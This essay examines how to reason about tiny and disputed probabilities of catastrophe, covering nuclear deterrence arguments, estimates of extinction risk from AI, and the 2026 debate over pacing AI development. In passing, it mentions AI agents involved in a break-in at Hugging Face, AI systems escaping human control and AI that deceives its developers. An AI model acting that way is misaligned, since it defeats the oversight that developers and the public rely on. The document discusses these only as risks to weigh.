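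Smith admits that his system could count a very probable outcome as negligible, which he calls troubling. He replies that people may set a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and that they are allowed, but not required, to ignore what falls below it. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, Smith (2026) answers two critics who object that risks add up, arguing that a reinterpretation of his theory avoids their criticisms "to an extent". For now, thresholds are better suited to saving time on trivial dangers than to deciding which catastrophes matter.

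### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A tiny probability usually comes from a calculation, and the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters so much for rare disasters. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

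An expert who calculates a risk of one in a billion has estimated only P(X given A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the expert's one in a billion. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the expert's estimate.

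A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on it. Even physicists with every reason to be careful make mistakes. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb produced 15 megatons and fallout that killed a Japanese fisherman.

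Ord and colleagues apply their formula to particle accelerators, which a few critics feared might destroy the Earth. One safety study for an American accelerator put the risk at less than two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The study relied partly on the Earth's survival without allowing for the anthropic shadow, a flaw that nobody noticed until the accelerator had been running for five years. The corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. For the Large Hadron Collider, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10^-40, which is more confidence than any human argument is reliable enough to justify.

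The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is wrong. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. If the risk were still only one in a billion after the argument failed, no correction would be needed. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what this number should be. They also answer the worry that their method would prohibit even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that to be harmless. They say that where there is no plausible way for an action to destroy the world, not doing it seems just as likely to cause disaster, so the two risks balance. This reply is sensible, but it means the correction depends on judging which dangers are plausible.

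Independent arguments can reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the earlier example, the contribution from error would then fall from one in a million to one in a billion.

The same correction applies to the published nuclear chain. If there were a 1% chance that the chain is badly wrong and the annual risk is really Ord's one in 100,000, that possibility would contribute a risk of one in 10 million a year, about 180 times the chain's own result.

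The correction matters much less for larger estimates. If someone puts the risk from AI at 3%, and there is a one in ten chance that their reasoning is worthless and the risk is really 0.1%, the combined estimate is 2.7%. Doubt can raise or lower an estimate of this size, but it can only really raise an estimate of one in a billion.

### Are the AI estimates good enough for policy?

The opposite complaint about AI is that people invent large probabilities without a proper calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for extinction from AI.

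One way to estimate a probability is from past frequencies. Insurers can predict car accidents because they have records of many similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species are weak evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligence. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that a trend fitted to deaths from present AI would describe present technology, while people are worried about future systems.

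A reliable theory would also make a very small probability estimate credible. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining counts of small impacts with the physics of an explosion. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another, so a forecaster could exaggerate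 rare dangers for a whole career without their track record revealing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government that restricts what people may do, for example by preventing companies from releasing open AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess is not enough. They still want governments to act, and recommend policies that would be useful across a wide range of estimates, including a negligible one. They also think forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as AI's effects on jobs, can help.

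Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can check who was right, and that they work well alongside scenarios and verbal predictions. She discloses that she worked for Metaculus. Her argument about accountability is strong for forecasts of AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept, but weak for forecasts of extinction, because nobody will be able to check them.

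A more effective reply is that governments have to choose something. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, for example, had no large statistical trials to draw on. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argued that if the probabilities are too unreliable to support restrictions on AI, they are also too unreliable to support the essay's confident claim that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger.

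How much the disagreement matters depends on how much harm the policy would do. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of extinction from AI. Counting only people now alive, it would save 400,000 expected lives if the risk is 0.01% and 120 million if the risk is 3%. The measure would be worthwhile on either estimate if it did as much harm as 10,000 deaths, but only on the higher estimate if it did as much harm as 10 million. In the second case, Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism would be hard to answer. Governments also need to know whether the measure would halve the risk, and an overall probability of doom doesn't help with that.

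### Uncertain but not tiny

As Price points out, the debated estimates of AI risk are far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. The tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3% support this. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, allowed for wide uncertainty in each step of the argument and still estimated about a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI that escapes human control. A 1% risk is a serious concern even without counting 10^16 future lives, and a rule of ignoring probabilities below one in a million would not exclude it.

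Someone who distrusts these estimates can't simply replace them with zero. Suppose the risk is 3% if the worried experts are right and nothing if they are wrong. The overall risk then falls below the break-even probability of one in 8,000 only if one is more than 99.5% sure that the experts are wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to this. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would feel obliged to give their number even half a per cent of weight. An estimate without evidence deserves no weight. The disagreement is therefore about whether the arguments and incidents behind the AI estimates are evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence that people can lose control of AI agents, and there is no similar evidence for an alien landing. But the break-in does little to show where between 0.01% and 3% the probability lies.

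Even when a risk is large, the probability that one person's work affects it can be tiny. Suppose 10,000 people work on a project that lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%. Each of them lowers it by one in 10 million on average, which is worth 800 expected lives. If they ignored probabilities below one in a million, each would conclude that their own work made no difference, although together they would save 8 million expected lives. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the economist and philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued that ignoring small probabilities does not remove the case for caring about the distant future. A government that can fund the whole project has an easier decision, because it can compare the full reduction of 0.1 percentage points with the cost.

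## Choosing in an arms race, where every option carries a risk

Snow asked his audience to choose between a risk and a certainty. Governments in an arms race hardly ever face that choice, because racing makes disaster possible rather than certain, and holding back is also risky. Giving up a weapon lowers the chance of one disaster and raises the chance of another, so a government has to compare the two changes.

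### The rule for two options

Let X be the loss from an existential catastrophe and D the loss from a lesser disaster. Suppose that, compared with racing, restraint lowers the probability of the first by a and raises the probability of the second by b. By expected value, restraint is better if

a × X > b × D, or equivalently X / D > b / a

Suppose restraint would cut existential risk from 5% to 3%, but raise the chance that a hostile rival comes to dominate the world from 20% to 50%. Existential risk falls by 2 percentage points and the chance of domination rises by 30, so restraint is worthwhile only if extinction is more than 15 times as bad as domination. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, domination would have to be less bad than about 530 million deaths for restraint to be worthwhile. If we also count future generations, and the rival's rule would end one day, extinction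 is easily more than 15 times as bad.

The answer can change if the rule might never end, because permanent world dictatorship is itself an existential catastrophe. Suppose domination has a one in ten chance of being permanent, and that permanent domination is as bad as extinction. Total existential risk is then 7% with racing (5% plus a tenth of 20%) and 8% with restraint (3% plus a tenth of 50%). In this example, restraint carries the greater existential risk whenever the chance of permanence is above one in 15.

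Because the rule uses only differences, a high level of danger is no argument for restraint unless restraint would lower it.

### McMahan's case against nuclear deterrence

In 1986 McMahan applied this kind of reasoning to American nuclear weapons, comparing the existing policy of deterrence with giving up the weapons unilaterally and relying on conventional defence.

1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for future generations, for Americans and their allies, and for everyone else.
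2. It is therefore considerably more important to prevent nuclear war than to prevent Soviet domination.
3. Deterrence will probably prevent Soviet domination, but it has a significant probability of leading to nuclear war, even within about 30 years.
4. Disarmament would make nuclear war less likely. It would make Soviet domination more likely, but not by significantly more.
5. The other bad effects of disarmament, such as a higher risk of conventional war, would not tip the balance.
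6. A policy is better if it lowers the probability of a very bad outcome, even if it raises the probability of a much less bad one, as long as the rise is not significantly greater than the fall and nothing else outweighs the gain.
7. Disarmament is therefore better than deterrence as the United States practised it.

In support of the first premise, McMahan argues that most people would find life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people already under it did. His argument about future generations borrows from Parfit. Soviet domination would change who met and when they had children, so eventually everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without it. Those people could not complain that domination had made their lives worse. McMahan also did not expect Soviet domination to last forever, and the Soviet Union broke up five years later.

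The third premise is more doubtful. McMahan pointed to false alarms, proliferation and accurate missiles that gave each side an incentive to strike first. The 30-year period he considered ended in 2016 without a nuclear war. That doesn't refute him, since even a 1% annual risk would have left a 74% chance of avoiding one. But he defined nuclear war as the extensive use of nuclear weapons, and the forecasts that put the risk of a war with more than 1,000 detonations at about 0.14% a year imply only a 4% chance over 30 years. Those forecasts cover the 2020s and later, and the danger may have been greater in the 1980s.

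If the chance of a large nuclear war was 4%, disarmament could lower it by at most 4 percentage points. The fourth premise then holds only if the chance of Soviet domination would have risen by not much more than that. McMahan admits that the Soviet Union might have used nuclear threats to force a disarmed America to surrender. But he argues that the United States could have rearmed, that other frightened countries would have built their own bombs, and that the Soviet Union could hardly have controlled such a large and hostile population. These are good reasons to doubt that domination was likely, but he concedes that how much its chance would have risen is speculative.

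He also counts a few nuclear strikes meant to force a surrender among the harms of domination, which makes disarmament look better at preventing nuclear war. Such strikes are a realistic danger, since the only nuclear attacks in history hit a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The sixth premise is weaker than expected value would support. If nuclear war is 50 times as bad as domination, the two-option rule permits a rise in the chance of domination up to 50 times as large as the fall in the chance of war. McMahan could therefore give up the fourth premise and still reach his conclusion. If disarmament lowered the chance of war by 4 percentage points and raised the chance of domination by 20, it would be better as long as nuclear war was more than five times as bad as domination. But he would then need a rough estimate of how much worse nuclear war is, which the sixth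 premise lets him avoid.

Kavka's principle of minimising the chance of any disaster seems to favour deterrence, because he thought disarmament was more likely to lead to domination than deterrence was to lead to war. McMahan replies that this comparison leaves out the chance of war after disarmament and the chance of domination under deterrence. Some invented figures show why these matter.

| Policy | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
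| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterrence | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Disarmament | 1% | 12% | 13% |

Domination after disarmament (12%) is more likely than war under deterrence (10%), yet disarmament has the lower overall chance of disaster. If the chance of domination under deterrence were 1% instead of 5%, deterrence would have the lower overall chance. Kavka designed his principle for people who can only rank the probabilities, and they may be unable to tell which of these cases they are in.

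### Lackey, his critics and a third option

Douglas Lackey, who criticised Goodin's method, tried to settle the question by counting deaths. He first published the argument in 1982 and summarises it in *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985). He estimated that a war between two nuclear powers would kill at least 15 times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. If lives are what matter, deterrence is better only if war under deterrence is less than one-fifteenth as likely as an attack after disarmament. For example, if deterrence carried a 2% chance of war, the chance of an attack after disarmament would have to exceed 30%. Lackey did not believe deterrence worked that well.

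Russell Hardin and Kavka published criticisms of Lackey's argument in 1983. Hardin compared disarmament by one side with disarmament by both, an option that Lackey's calculation leaves out. If the probabilities are as uncertain as Kavka's principle assumes, Lackey's test can't resolve much, because informed people could easily disagree by a factor of 15 about how likely an attack on a disarmed country would be. Lackey's ratio also covers only deaths, and he acknowledged that many people worried about nuclear blackmail too.

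By 1985 Lackey had turned from total deaths to fairness. The countries that practised deterrence held a third of the world's population, so the other two thirds bore the risk without having any such weapons. He imagined a nuclear winter that killed 200 million people outside the United States. American drivers, who by his figures killed about 20,000 people a year, would need 10,000 years to kill as many. Deterrence would therefore be as safe for outsiders as driving was for Americans only if it could last 10,000 years without such a catastrophe, and he doubted that anyone could honestly believe that. A government that counts only its own citizens' losses will underestimate the harm its policy could cause. The comparison doesn't show that disarmament is better, though, since a war after disarmament could also harm outsiders.

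McMahan thought a third policy, minimal deterrence, might be better than either. The United States would keep only the smallest arsenal that could reliably deter a nuclear attack. Fewer weapons would make extinction less likely if war came, and if the remaining weapons could survive a first strike, the Soviet Union would gain no new opportunity for blackmail. In the rule's terms, a would be positive and b zero, so nobody would need to know how much worse nuclear war is than domination. The United States could also learn from the Soviet response what to expect from full disarmament. The argument depends on a small arsenal being hard to destroy, which is a technical question that people can study.

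### What each side of the AI debate calls certain

People who want to race to build powerful AI and people who want to slow down both use Snow's form of argument, but they disagree about which harm is certain.

| | Case for racing | Case for slowing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm presented as certain | China takes the lead if the United States slows | People lose control of AI if the race continues |
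| Harm presented as a risk | People lose control of AI | A rival gets ahead |
| Conclusion | Keep going | Slow down or stop |

David Sacks, who used to coordinate AI policy at the White House, put the first argument most bluntly. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said of a plan for government testing of new models, "China's gonna win if we do this." *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) gives similar statements. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by an OpenAI co-founder and a venture capital firm, argued that rules would let China gain superiority in AI. In May, President Trump postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models, saying that America was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that. He signed a weaker version in June.

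The most famous statement of the second argument is the title of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A Chinese lead in AI would not automatically result in Chinese domination of the world, so the case for racing omits a conditional probability, as does the argument that one detonation would lead to extinction. The case for slowing also needs a conditional probability: the chance that we would lose everything if AI systems escaped control.

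Governments have also been wrong about whether they were in a race. In the late 1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by about 1960. In 1961 it found four, when the United States had about 40, but fear of a "missile gap" had already accelerated the American programme. Governments can also underestimate a rival, as when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb years before many American officials expected it. Better intelligence about a rival can therefore be very valuable, because the risk of restraint depends on whether the rival is really racing. In the earlier example, restraint raised the chance of domination by 30 points. If that increase occurs only when the rival is racing, and there is an even chance that it is, the expected increase is 15 points, and extinction only needs to be 7.5 times as bad as domination for restraint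 to be worthwhile.

### A halt, and whether it would hold

Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, consider extinction the default result of building superintelligence soon. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they argue that governments should build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere, and eventually use it for a worldwide halt that might last decades. They compare this plan with three others.

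| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American government project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Little regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt is rated at least as good as every alternative in every column, so on these ratings nobody needs to weigh one danger against another. But the ratings are the judgement of two researchers, and they describe a halt that countries have agreed to and can enforce. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving one as its first drawback. If one country secretly broke the halt, the ratings would be very different, because that country might gain a large lead and would probably take less care than an open project. The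 medium rating for a lasting bad regime also matters, because a body able to stop AI research everywhere would have a power that an authoritarian government could abuse. Barnett and Scher think careful design and shared enforcement could limit that danger.

The two-option rule shows how much depends on who takes part. The figures below are invented.

| Who slows down | Fall in existential risk | Rise in chance of domination | Extinction must be worse by a factor of more than |
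| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The United States alone | 0.5 points | 30 points | 60 |
| The United States and China, with poor checks | 1.5 points | 15 points | 10 |
| The United States and China, with good checks | 2 points | 3 points | 1.5 |

A country that slows AI development alone takes on most of the danger of falling behind, while its rival keeps producing most of the danger from AI. Reliable inspections lower the danger of cheating, so they can make an agreement that otherwise looks reckless easy to defend.

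### The pacing debate of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September 2026, the head of Anthropic sought a position between racing and halting (Amodei, 2026). He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable group of agents might do. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each AI company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. He argued that slowing made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thought that with current models to study, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

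That estimate conflicts with another of his figures. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States alone took an extra year or two, it would use up its whole lead. His plan therefore works only if China slows as well or something else holds it back. He proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and protecting American models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If those measures doubled the lead, a year's delay would be much less dangerous. But they could make China less willing to cooperate. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which saw the plan as an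 attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed with Amodei, but Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* that Altman had told his staff he worried competitors would not coordinate. Like a country, a company that slows down alone gives up its position without much reducing the total danger.

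Some coordination still followed. The White House reached an agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and a voluntary accord with leading companies recommended outside scrutiny. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. He still opposed a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build the next one, although Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. One would expect a company to set itself a shorter wait when it can't make its competitors wait too. Google, for instance, had released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

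Critics objected to the plan for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but doesn't want the company winning the race to decide its speed. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who would regulate it. On the other side, Congressman Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry to raise its safety standards also pushes competitors to build superintelligence faster.

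People who argue for racing tend to overlook the harm raised in the last criticism. A country or company that speeds up to stay ahead may cause its rivals to speed up too. If they do, its lead stays the same, so b is close to zero, and everyone has less time to make the technology safe. Ferguson makes a related argument from the Cold War, when the superpowers eventually agreed to limit weapons that neither would give up alone. Nuclear agreements had the advantage, though, that inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is doing.

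### The deaths that delay would not prevent

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) adds a harm that both sides often leave out, which is the deaths that a safe superintelligence might prevent. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases it might cure or ageing it might slow. One could therefore say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, because a roulette player who puts the gun down is safe.

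He considers only people now alive, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for another 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

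Waiting until the technology is safer is a third option, besides launching now and never launching. When Bostrom includes it, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. The delay is short if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when the speed of research is in between, or when the initial risk is very high. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

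A simpler calculation can be applied to the pacing debate. At 62 million deaths a year, each person has about a 0.8% chance of dying during a one-year delay. If nearly all the value lies in the long life afterwards, waiting a year is worthwhile when it lowers a 10% risk of catastrophe to below about 9.3%. Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly, so if he is right, his plan is worthwhile even without counting future generations. A 30-year halt is harder to justify on the same terms. About 21% of people now alive would die while they waited, so even a halt that removed all the danger would be worthwhile only if the original risk was above 21%, as Barnett and Scher evidently think it is.

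The answer changes if future people count. With 10^16 future lives at stake, a 30-year delay that lowered existential risk by one in five million would be worthwhile despite the 1.9 billion deaths during it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best from this point of view. But *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that delay also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other existential risks that a safe superintelligence might reduce. If those add up to 0.1% a year, 30 years of delay add about 3 percentage points, so the delay lowers total risk only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than that.

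Bostrom's critics object mainly to what he leaves out. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Others compare the 97% threshold to killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live far longer. That would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would call it a good deal. Averages also hide conflicts between people. If AI added 20 years to each life, someone with eight years left would gain from a launch with a 71% risk of death, while someone with 60 years left should refuse any risk above 25%.

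In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that the best timing, all things considered, would also depend on other important factors. Given that qualification, the paper is a strong argument against treating delay as harmless, but it gives only weak support for any particular launch date.

### When nobody needs to compare

Governments can sometimes avoid the comparison because one measure reduces both kinds of harm. People often overlook this when they worry that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information.

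Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. However, the experiments measured what people said after reading a few headlines. A parliament with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, could still neglect one danger for the other.

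Vermeer argues in Scientific American that responsible ways of developing AI reduce both the risk of extinction and lesser but more certain harms. He also recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching for new diseases, all of which would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone. Outside evaluators in AI companies could also reduce both kinds of risk, because they might notice an AI system that deceives its developers or a faulty safeguard that lets criminals use the system for fraud. A government can support such measures without deciding how likely extinction is, as long as they don't cost much.

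Measures that sacrifice benefits are different, as Vermeer's own argument about a shutdown shows. He rejects a shutdown because people care a great deal about the benefits of AI, and says that stopping makes sense only for those who don't. That goes too far, because Bostrom gives the benefits enormous weight in his calculation and still finds that waiting is better when the risk would fall fast enough.

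The choice is hardest with open models. Barnett and Scher warn that releasing highly capable models openly would help terrorists develop biological weapons. They add that it would spread the ability to do advanced AI research, so more parties would have to join any future halt. But restrictions would almost certainly do harm too. Independent researchers would be less free to examine the models, small companies would depend on large ones, and a few firms and governments would control a powerful technology.

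Suppose a restriction lowered the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, saving 800,000 expected lives among people now alive, but slowed medical research enough to cause 100,000 deaths. By expected value, it would be worthwhile. But if it also concentrated power enough to raise the chance of permanent dictatorship by 0.02 points, it would increase existential risk overall, in addition to causing the 100,000 deaths. Delaying open release by some months would concentrate power for less time and give defenders a chance to prepare, but it would do little against a weapon with no defence. For models that could help people make such a weapon, governments therefore have to estimate the risks of both extinction and permanent dictatorship.
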